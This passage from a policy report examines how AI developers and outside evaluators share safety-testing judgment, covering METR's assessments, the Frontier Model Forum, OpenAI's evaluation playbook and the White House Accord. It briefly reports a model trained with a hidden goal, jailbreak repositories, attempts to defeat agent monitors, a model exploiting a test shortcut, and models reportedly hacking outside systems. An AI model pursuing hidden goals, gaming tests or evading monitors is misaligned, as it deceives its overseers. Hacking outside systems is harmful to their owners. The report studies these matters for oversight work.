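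McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard measures the quality of the report, not of the test, so a developer could get full credit for honestly describing a weak test. An experienced reader would probably notice, and the standard is meant to give such readers enough detail to judge for themselves. But readers who have never tested a model may not know what a serious test looks like.

Other guidance covers what outside evaluators need from a developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

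| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | They also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | Models that are significantly more capable |
| AL3 | They can examine the model's internal workings fully and train it further | Comprehensive | Very large advances, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

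Time also limits what evaluators can do. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and UK AISI, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agreed level of access would save evaluators from negotiating these terms each time, but they would still have to decide how to use the access.

The same paper lists the risk that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge about one company's systems to another. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a threat to security and intellectual property, and suggest safeguards such as confidentiality agreements. In nuclear power, by contrast, INPO saw the knowledge that reviewers took home from other companies' plants as a benefit. A confidentiality agreement broad enough to protect a model's design might also stop an evaluator from telling the next company about a mistake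 that any tester could make.

### When to stop and how to read a strange answer

Two decisions show how far the written guidance goes.

| Decision | What the guidance covers | What testers still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop trying to get more out of a model | Methods to consider, tiers of effort, and what to report about methods and resources | Whether more work would raise the score, and whether a real attacker would do that work |
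| How to read an ambiguous transcript | Known kinds of refusal, scoring rules, and what to report about graders' disagreements | Whether a partial answer is useful, and whether a failure came from the model or the test |

Suppose two teams try the same methods for eight weeks. One team's scores stop rising after two weeks, while the other's are still rising on the last day. Both teams would list the same methods, but only the first has much reason to think it has found the model's limit.

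Under STREAM, developers also report whether they tested the model under different conditions and the results, which would reveal some of this difference. In the sample text, the imaginary model's average score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% when testers give it more supporting software and resources and keep the best of five answers. Neither the sample text nor UK AISI's tiers of effort shows what the next attempt might have added, which a careful reader would want to know.

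The dataset makers gave several examples of answers that were hard to classify. A model might refuse a request and then fulfil it in the same answer. It might respond to a question about building a bomb with instructions that would never work. Some testers weren't sure whether engaging with the request was enough to count as a failure of the model's safeguards, or whether the instructions also had to be accurate. Others found that a prompt worked once and then never again.

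In some of these cases, access to a model's written reasoning can help evaluators distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability, as Charnock and colleagues note. STREAM also helps, because developers have to report how they dealt with disagreements between human graders. In its sample text, three graders discuss each disputed question for 15 minutes and leave it out of the results if they can't agree.

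Graders would probably learn most from each other in those discussions, as the long covid teams did when they discussed patients. A published score would not preserve the graders' reasoning, and another developer might learn most from the questions they dropped.

### Four teams look for a hidden goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reports an exercise in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. They then asked four teams, who did not know the goal or how the model had been trained, to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause.

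Three teams discovered the goal, and all three could examine the model's internal workings and training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. This supports giving outside evaluators deeper access. The fourth team might have succeeded with the same access as the others, but the teams may also have differed in skill, and four teams are too few to rule out luck.

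The exercise is still a useful model for measuring judgment, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. It resembles the test on prepared transcripts proposed at the start, but covers a whole investigation. To compare skill, researchers would need to give many teams the same access and time, and include some models with no hidden goal to count false alarms.

If a randomly chosen half of the teams worked alongside experienced investigators, the exercise could also show what that contact adds to written documents. Each round would need new models, since once a solution is published, later teams could look it up. Success might not carry over to real products, because a goal that researchers plant on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident.

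### Whether software will replace human testers

There may be little point in building networks to share human skill if software can soon do this work better than people. Of the 15 testers in Ren and colleagues' main group, 11 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on them, complaining that they were inaccurate or did not suit their needs. The testers Singh and colleagues interviewed mostly expected automation to complement people.

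This is weak evidence about current tools, because Singh's interviews are mostly from 2023, both studies came out by 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. Testers also have little choice but to automate much of the work. One of the dataset makers had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, far too many for people to read.

So far, automation has often moved human judgment to a different point in the process. One researcher read a model's answers until he saw patterns, then wrote instructions for a stronger model to assess the rest. Another warned Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that people were using automated judges without first checking whether the judges suited the task. A third found that an automated judge could give different scores for the same prompt, so he used three, but their agreement would prove little if they all made the same mistake. If a network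 persuaded every developer to adopt the same judge, all of them could miss the same problems.

Software may eventually handle these checks too, even for faults that nobody has described. Developers could test this by giving automated investigators the same hidden-goal exercises as human teams. If the software consistently did better, sharing it would be more useful than arranging meetings between testers, except perhaps on questions of value, such as how much risk to accept.

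### Whether old lessons apply to new models

Experience with one generation of models could also mislead testers about the next. Nineteen of the 22 dataset makers studied only single exchanges, with one prompt and one answer to assess. Those who looked at longer conversations found that a model could refuse a harmful request made directly but comply later in a conversation that hid the request's purpose. A tester trained only on single exchanges might wrongly conclude that a model was safe, and would be even less prepared for models that work on a task for hours.

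But the academic who had tested several models said her knowledge accumulated. Both could be true of different kinds of knowledge. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may stop working once the developer fixes the problem. Habits such as doubting a surprisingly low score, reading the failed attempts and checking the grader should remain useful for longer. This is a guess, because none of the interview studies followed testers from one generation of models to the next.

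If it is right, a quick message to a colleague may be a better way to share short-lived tricks than a formal standard, which could be out of date by the time everyone agrees on it. But personal contact can also preserve outdated habits. Testers at another company would have good reason to trust an expert with years of experience, and both they and the expert might fail to notice that the advice no longer applied.

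## What AI developers and evaluators have shared so far

Competing AI developers already exchange some of what they learn from safety testing through an industry agreement, tests of each other's models, and outside evaluators who work with several companies. Governments run their own network. Depending on the arrangement, people may share a file (such as a collection of prompts), a finding (such as a warning that a model has a dangerous ability), or a method for running a test. They may also work side by side for several weeks, which is how the sapphire physicists learned to distrust a low reading.

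| Exchange | Participants | What mainly passed between them |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, from March 2025 | Six developers | Files and findings |
| Tests of each other's models, mid-2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Findings |
| METR's assessments, 2026 | METR and up to four developers at a time | Findings, plus weeks of work inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Government network, since November 2024 | Nine countries and the European Union | Methods, with some joint testing |
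| OpenAI's playbook, May 2026 | OpenAI and its outside evaluators | Methods |

### Six companies share known dangers

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they can tell each other about weaknesses in models and safeguards, people trying to break into or manipulate a model, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons.

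Companies may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all tied to safety or security. One is testing, so a company may use a rival's warning to build a benchmark or a red-teaming exercise. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

In von Hippel's terms, these limits mean a developer loses less by sharing, because a rival that may use a technique only for safety gains less from it commercially. But it's harder to restrict the use of an idea than of a file. An engineer who learns during a safety test how to get better answers from a model will still know how when she returns to product work.

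None of the three categories clearly covers lessons from a bad test. A company that warns its rivals about a dangerous ability might also explain how it got the model to show that ability. But a team that got a falsely low score because its model was refusing tasks might see nothing to report, since it found no new danger, even though other testers could learn a lot from the mistake.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* lists some of what the companies have shared, including security weaknesses, improved safety protocols and repositories of jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Most of this is codified, so a company can, for example, run a repository of jailbreaks against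 its own model without speaking to whoever compiled it.

Sharing files may also pass on some judgment. The Forum warns that information without context or clear relevance can become "low-value noise". It says it keeps the agreement narrow partly to bring together the teams working on each risk. Neither of its accounts describes how often those teams talk or what they discuss.

The Forum reported in 2026 that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gave no figures for how much the companies shared or how many problems they fixed as a result. It could publish some figures without revealing secrets, such as how many of the shared jailbreaks worked on other members' models when those members received them, and how many still worked three months later. Comparing these figures with those for jailbreaks that a company had found but not yet shared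 would help separate the effect of the agreement from the background trend.

The agreement also leaves out the developers that may need it most. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which is among the six companies in the agreement. Meta, which is one of the six, rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. This could be because sharing helped, or because companies that were already improving were the ones that joined. The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership.

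The Forum thinks near misses belong in voluntary channels like its own agreement, not in compulsory reports to government. It expects companies to hold back if telling their peers about a problem could oblige them to tell a regulator too. INPO's reviews continued even though some findings had to go to the nuclear regulator, but an AI developer could leave the Forum's agreement much more easily than a nuclear company could leave INPO.

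### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed. The models generally did well on conflicting instructions, and in the tests for made-up facts they often refused to answer when they might have been wrong.

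The companies gave each other findings and access but little training, since each used tests its own staff already knew. But trying a familiar test on an unfamiliar model can expose assumptions behind the test. A model that declines to answer can't make anything up, so a test that counts only false answers would score a very cautious model above a more useful one. Testers who had used it only on their own company's models, with that company's pattern of refusals, might not have noticed how much refusals affected the scores.

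The exercise went ahead despite a commercial dispute. Engadget reported that, in the month the results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models, against Anthropic's terms of service. Safety testers and product engineers use a rival's model in much the same way, by sending it prompts and studying the answers, so it is hard to give one group access without the other.

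The companies may have repeated the exercise in private, but their later public statements are about independent evaluators. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. The update names no rival frontier developer. OpenAI's playbook, discussed below, draws on tests of its models by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research. A single exchange could still have taught both companies something, but managers in Nanchang built trust by meeting repeatedly.

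### Evaluators who work inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit, has spent more time inside frontier developers than most outsiders. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public details METR could publish. METR then wrote a public report, which did not need the companies' approval.

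The private reports may have been the best opportunity to pass on judgment, because each company heard from people who were examining three of its rivals at the same time. INPO's private comments to chief executives served a similar purpose. But confidentiality limits what METR's staff can say. METR (2026) said in February that it sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed. Only the researchers directly involved know about a company's non-public models, and they refer to those models by code name. An evaluator can still start work at the next company with a better idea of where to look, without revealing where the idea came from.

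The companies could also leave the pilot silently before approving any non-public information for the report, so readers can't know whether another company started and then withdrew. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A steel engineer who depended on friends at other firms might have been similarly tactful. But comparisons between companies are what would help a developer find out whether its testing is unusually weak.

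METR's *Updates* page lists two closer collaborations. In one, published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). In the other, published in October, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing similar work at OpenAI.

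METR's visit to Anthropic began when a member of Anthropic's staff proposed it, separately from the formal risk assessment. This is a rare documented case of one person's initiative leading practitioners from different organisations to work together. Within seven months, METR had done much the same at OpenAI. If METR's staff applied there what they had learned at Anthropic, this would be the kind of transfer that a practitioner network is supposed to produce, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether they did.

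METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys and internal data on models, computing power and staffing. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

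Much of what the team learned stayed between METR and Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

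METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations very uncertain. Evaluators at other companies could have learned a lot from seeing how experienced people weighed the evidence, but they got only the conclusion, much like readers of the early laser articles.

The terms of evaluators' access have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report using only the company's internal version. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. In October, the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, hoping to close the gap between what evaluators and its own staff understand about its systems.

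METR has also worked with Google DeepMind and Amazon, is a partner of UK AISI and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. It may therefore carry more judgment between developers than they share directly. Like the government laboratory that helped the British laser builders, METR has practical experience and doesn't compete with the organisations it helps.

METR is not fully independent of the companies whose models it assesses. It takes no payment for its assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models, which it also needs for its research. A company that disliked its conclusions could make that research harder by restricting access.

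METR announces in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it has also released its software for running very large numbers of evaluations, Hawk, for anyone to use. At least one government unit uses it. Hawk can save a new team months of engineering, but the team will still have to decide which evaluations to run and whether to trust the results.

### What government testers could and couldn't agree on

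The government network that wrote the guidance on automated evaluation began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore led its first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. When several teams test the same model, any systematic difference in their scores has to come from the way they tested it, so the teams have to explain choices that each had taken for granted.

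Some of these choices are easy to overlook, such as which company to buy access to a model from. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model may have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it, for instance because one has compressed it to save computing power. Two careful teams could therefore get different scores if they bought access from different companies.

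In late 2025, the network's members met researchers and companies in San Diego. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they agreed evaluators should have a clear purpose, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and check the quality of their results, even when money is short. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be or which measures to prioritize when a team can't afford them all. They also left open what information evaluators should share, because a detailed account of how to bring out a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it.

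Few testers would object to the agreed principles, but these give little help in hard cases. The unresolved questions depend more on judgment. The long covid collaborative had the same difficulty when it tried to agree on standards.

The network's July 2026 guidance is more practical and is mainly for new evaluators outside the AI companies. It advises testers to begin with two to five questions and read how the model handles them before tuning anything. It also advises them to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why. These records would cover the failed attempts that STREAM's checklist leaves out.

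The guidance also recommends checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. This is a good way to catch a badly hosted model but a poor way to catch weak elicitation by the developer, because an evaluator who makes the same mistake will get a similar score and feel reassured.

### OpenAI advises the people who test its models

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) contains some of the most specific advice a developer has published. Much of it concerns the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.5 model did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in view, so a tester who used a simpler harness would have underestimated the model.

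OpenAI also describes how much the testing budget can affect a model's score. When UK AISI raised the amount of text a model could process in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends that when a score is still rising, evaluators report it as a lower bound, not the model's limit, which would give readers information that a list of methods leaves out.

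Scores can be too high as well. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited a shortcut in the test in some of its apparent successes. Once METR discounted these, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI suggests explaining in reports which successes the testers disqualified and why, which would let readers at other companies follow the reasoning.

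The obvious worry is that OpenAI is writing the rules for evaluating its own models. It asks evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and gives them guidance on getting the most out of its models. It also hopes the playbook will inform national and international standards.

Evaluators still have good reason to listen to OpenAI. Its staff know things about its models that outsiders would take weeks to discover, and the Codex test is a minimum that evaluators are free to go beyond. Much of the advice would also make OpenAI's models look more capable, and so more dangerous. A company that wanted easy tests probably wouldn't ask evaluators to spend ten times as much on them.

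The advice could still narrow what evaluators look for, as inside knowledge of a model's training did for some red-teamers in China. OpenAI also suggests using the open-source version of Codex to compare coding agents from different companies on equal terms. A rival's model may do worse in software designed around OpenAI's models, and the playbook itself warns that a standard harness can understate what a model can do. Evaluators could reduce this risk by also testing each model in its developer's harness, though that would cost more.

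The playbook is a partial exception to the idea that developers will keep elicitation methods secret, as the Nanchang managers did with the grant. But OpenAI gave up little by publishing it, because users of its products would benefit from the better harness whether or not the company explained it to testers. OpenAI may be more secretive about techniques it has not yet built into a product.

### People who change employers

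Staff who move between companies could pass on more judgment than any of these arrangements, because they bring their habits and work alongside their new colleagues every day. Several of the laser laboratories learned this way. AI safety staff also move between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, joined Anthropic in 2024.

It is much harder to find out what such people change. A company may hire an experienced evaluator because it has already decided to take testing more seriously, so its tests might have improved anyway. Confidentiality agreements also make it risky for new arrivals to explain where an idea came from. Researchers could compare how companies tested their models before and after senior testers moved, but with so few developers, they would learn more from interviewing the new arrivals' colleagues.

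### Looking for symbolic compliance

In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to red-team their models and protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures showed they had kept these promises. OpenAI had the highest overall score, at 83%. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

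A company that scored zero may still protect its weights very well, since security staff have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. With red-teaming, it is easier to overrate a company, because it can publicise an exercise without revealing how hard the testers tried. A company could earn credit even for an exercise like the Chinese one in which a boss hinted that the defenders should win.

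The Future of Life Institute's index has a similar limitation. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a broader set of evaluations and works with a variety of outside testers. Both are probably good signs, but a company could add more tests and outside testers without changing any decision about its models.

A record of what a company did after receiving advice is more informative than the fact that an outside review took place. In October 2025, METR published details of its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, together with OpenAI's follow-up. The Frontier Model Forum has published nothing as specific about how one member responded to information from another.

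Public disagreement is another sign that a review was more than a formality, since an organisation that existed only to reassure the public would be unlikely to publish it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR later updated the review and published both versions, with an appendix on the differences.

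Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks it may be too early to talk of auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Companies do report scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could therefore follow every agreed procedure and still learn little about the danger.

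Cotra also argues that safety standards can't develop if they rest on judgment that outsiders can't examine. Through private exchange, six or seven organisations could become very good at interpreting ambiguous evidence, but a regulator or a new developer would still have to take their word for it. Because of the redactions at Anthropic, outsiders already have to take METR's word for its reading of the most informative evidence.

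## Conditions for passing on evaluation and red-teaming judgment between AI developers

AI developers mostly exchange files and findings, but a programme meant to improve testers' judgment would need a different design. Research on other industries suggests five features to consider: direct observation of other people's work, repeated contact, shared data on results, consequences for companies that lag behind, and reviewers who don't depend on the company they review. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

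### How well the evidence supports each feature

Direct observation has the best support. The laser builders and sapphire physicists Collins studied learned from visits what they had not learned from print. The addiction clinics that an expert visited and then coached also improved, while those with only group calls did not. However, no trial has separated the effect of watching from the effects of the advice and deadlines that came with it. In AI, METR's three-week stays at Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest equivalent.

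Observing experts may be easier in AI than in surgery or nuclear power because testers work on screens. A developer could record an experienced tester reading a batch of transcripts and explaining why she believes some results and doubts others. Viewers couldn't ask her questions, but for simple tasks, trainee surgeons seem to have learned from expert videos much of what they learned from coaches.

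Repeated contact builds trust, as Cai and Szeidl showed when they compared managers' regular groups with a single extra meeting. It is less clear whether repetition teaches skill, because monthly calls did little for the addiction clinics but four weeks of worksheets helped the call-centre agents. What people do when they meet probably matters more. A second meeting is still valuable if the first one fails, as the Glasgow physicists found. The Frontier Model Forum hasn't said how often testers at its member AI developers talk to each other.

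The evidence on whether sharing outcome data improves practice is mixed. Heart surgeons in northern New England improved after comparing their patients' death rates, but surgeons in Massachusetts also improved without any statewide reporting. Some English intensive care units dismissed their bad figures. AI developers have no agreed outcome to compare in the first place.

One possible measure is how often a later test elicits much more capability from a model than the developer did before release. Developers that invite the most outside testing would look worst on this measure, so a fair comparison would need models that had received similar amounts of outside testing.

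Sanctions against companies that lag on safety affect whether a company acts on good judgment more than whether its staff have good judgment. The owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant ignored INPO's reviewers until the government regulator closed the plant. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, somebody at OpenAI already had the necessary judgment, and meeting testers from other companies would not have solved the problem. But no trial has isolated the effect of sanctions, and pressure can also produce paperwork, as it did in some English intensive care units. No group of AI developers has powers like INPO's.

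The evidence that independence helps people learn is weak. INPO's reviewers worked for other member companies, and outside certification of Responsible Care had no detectable benefit. Outsiders still need independent reviewers because they can't check the work themselves. Learners may benefit more from a teacher who isn't a competitor, such as METR.

Different people may also need to do the coaching and the grading. A tester might show a coach a mistake that she would hide from an inspector whose report goes to the board. INPO's teams did both jobs, but they had the backing of an insurer and a regulator. A voluntary AI programme might do better to keep coaching visits separate from graded reviews.

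### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. (Reports from December list SpaceX instead of xAI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

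The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
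| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They also arrive a month before the companies need to have any minimum standards, so a company might ask its new auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave open who may carry out an assessment, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

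The auditors' task is to find out whether controls are "operating as intended". Suppose one control requires a company's staff to read the transcripts of surprising results. The Accord permits an auditor to check this either by counting the signed forms or by drawing 30 transcripts at random, reading them herself and comparing her conclusions with the staff's. Only the second method would test the staff's judgment, and arguing about the disagreements might improve it.

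The signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out better standards and practices, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). None of the December deadlines covers these meetings. If the companies send policy staff, the meetings will probably produce a document. They could work more like the long covid teams' discussions of patients if the companies instead send testers, each with a case that fooled their own team for a while.

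### A self-regulator without a government behind it

Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were already discussing their own standards body before Amodei called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

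Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies modelled the planned body, whose name is tentative, on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored it. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it didn't win enough support within the administration.

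FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. An authority with neither the power to penalize its members nor government supervision would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

Testing standards could still deal with faults that testers already know about, as long as somebody checks. For example, they could require someone to read a sample of failed attempts. But a standard could fix the form of evaluation too early and encourage the kind of copying seen among hospitals that adopted quality management late. A short expiry date would make the authority review whether each standard still worked.

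Incident reports would pass on judgment only if the authority defined "incident" to include mistakes in testing, such as missed refusals, as well as actual harm.

Certifying auditors is probably the authority's best chance to improve judgment. An exam on its standards would show that candidates had read them. Instead, the authority could have candidates investigate prepared models with known faults, then work alongside an experienced auditor before leading an audit. Surgeons train in roughly this way. This training would be slow and expensive, and the authority would have to find enough experienced auditors to teach the rest.

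### What deeper audits would add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan. AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, led the work, and the many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which carry out such assessments themselves. The paper calls for outside experts with deep access to confidential information to verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices as a whole. An auditor might examine a model's internal workings, see how the company divides its computing power, read the minutes of safety decisions and interview staff.

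They define four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | A baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on what the company says, and a wider look at company-level risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
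| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Still fewer assumptions; at AAL-4, auditors can rule out serious deception by the company | Research first, because neither is feasible yet |

Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and could change the scope when they found something odd. Their conclusions would lapse when the underlying facts changed, for example after a major model update. This leaves much more room for judgment than a checklist does. The reports would include the auditors' reasoning and recommendations, and a company's testers could learn a lot from reading why an experienced outsider disagreed with them, if the company shows them the full report. The plan mentions boards and executives as readers.

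With outside audits, learning would pass between auditors and companies, not directly between the companies' own testers. Confidentiality would limit what an auditor could tell one developer about the others, as it does for METR. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and AI companies, in either direction. These periods protect independence, because an auditor who hopes for a job at a developer next year may go easy on it. But they also slow the movement of skilled people, and INPO's members learned from each other through lent staff. A separate coaching programme could let testers work at other organisations without giving them any part in an audit's verdict.

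Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise". They propose a nonprofit that would audit the auditors and could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. They also want government buyers to require audits and insurers to make clear whether they cover AI risks. If insurers read the audits before setting a price, AI developers would face some of the pressure that nuclear companies' collective insurer puts on them.

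Payment remains a weakness because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues call for standard contract terms to prevent this and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

The three plans differ most in who would see the testers' work and what would happen to a company that did it badly.

| | White House Accord | Standards Authority | Brundage and colleagues |
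|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct observation** | Depends on the auditor's contract | Not announced | Auditors see internal records and interview staff |
| **Contact between developers** | Regular meetings, participants unspecified | Joint work on standards | None planned between testers |
| **Shared results** | Reports to each company's board | Incident reports | Published summaries of audits |
| **Consequences** | The board sees that problems get fixed | Not announced | Trouble with insurers and government buyers |
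| **Independence** | Required but not defined | The companies run it | Disclosure, standard terms and cooling-off periods |

As they stand, the Accord and the Standards Authority would mostly involve checking documents, although the companies could change that by giving auditors different instructions and sending different people to meetings. In the audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors would exercise judgment and pass some of it on. None of the plans includes the kind of joint work on real cases that the evidence most supports.

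### Whether competition law forbids these conversations

Competition law, or antitrust law in the United States, limits what rivals may agree on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over how the law should treat companies that agree to slow down or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep smaller competitors out. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

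Comparing transcripts is much narrower than agreeing on a slowdown. Testers do not need to discuss prices, customers or release dates, and the organisers can keep those subjects off the agenda. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI seems to agree. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks and that collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

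Uncertainty about antitrust law can still stop lawful conversations, because a company lawyer who isn't sure of the law can easily say no when a tester asks for permission. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep the law from discouraging legitimate security work. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited antitrust exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson describes the exemption as reportedly part of a defence bill, but Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported only an attempt to add it.

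Like the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, the proposed exemption might not cover a team that wanted to explain how it misread its own test. Official guidance that discussing testing methods and mistakes is acceptable, with a list of subjects to avoid, would probably help testers more than a wider exemption. Such guidance would probably also be harder for companies to abuse.

### Secrets, dangerous details and confessions

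Developers have good commercial reasons to protect their best elicitation methods, and the Nanchang managers' silence about the grant suggests that friendly meetings won't change this. But people can practise judgment together without using anyone's latest model. Two teams could investigate an older model, an open-weight model, or a model that researchers had built with planted faults. They would reveal how they think about evidence, and perhaps a few tricks, but not what their next product can do.

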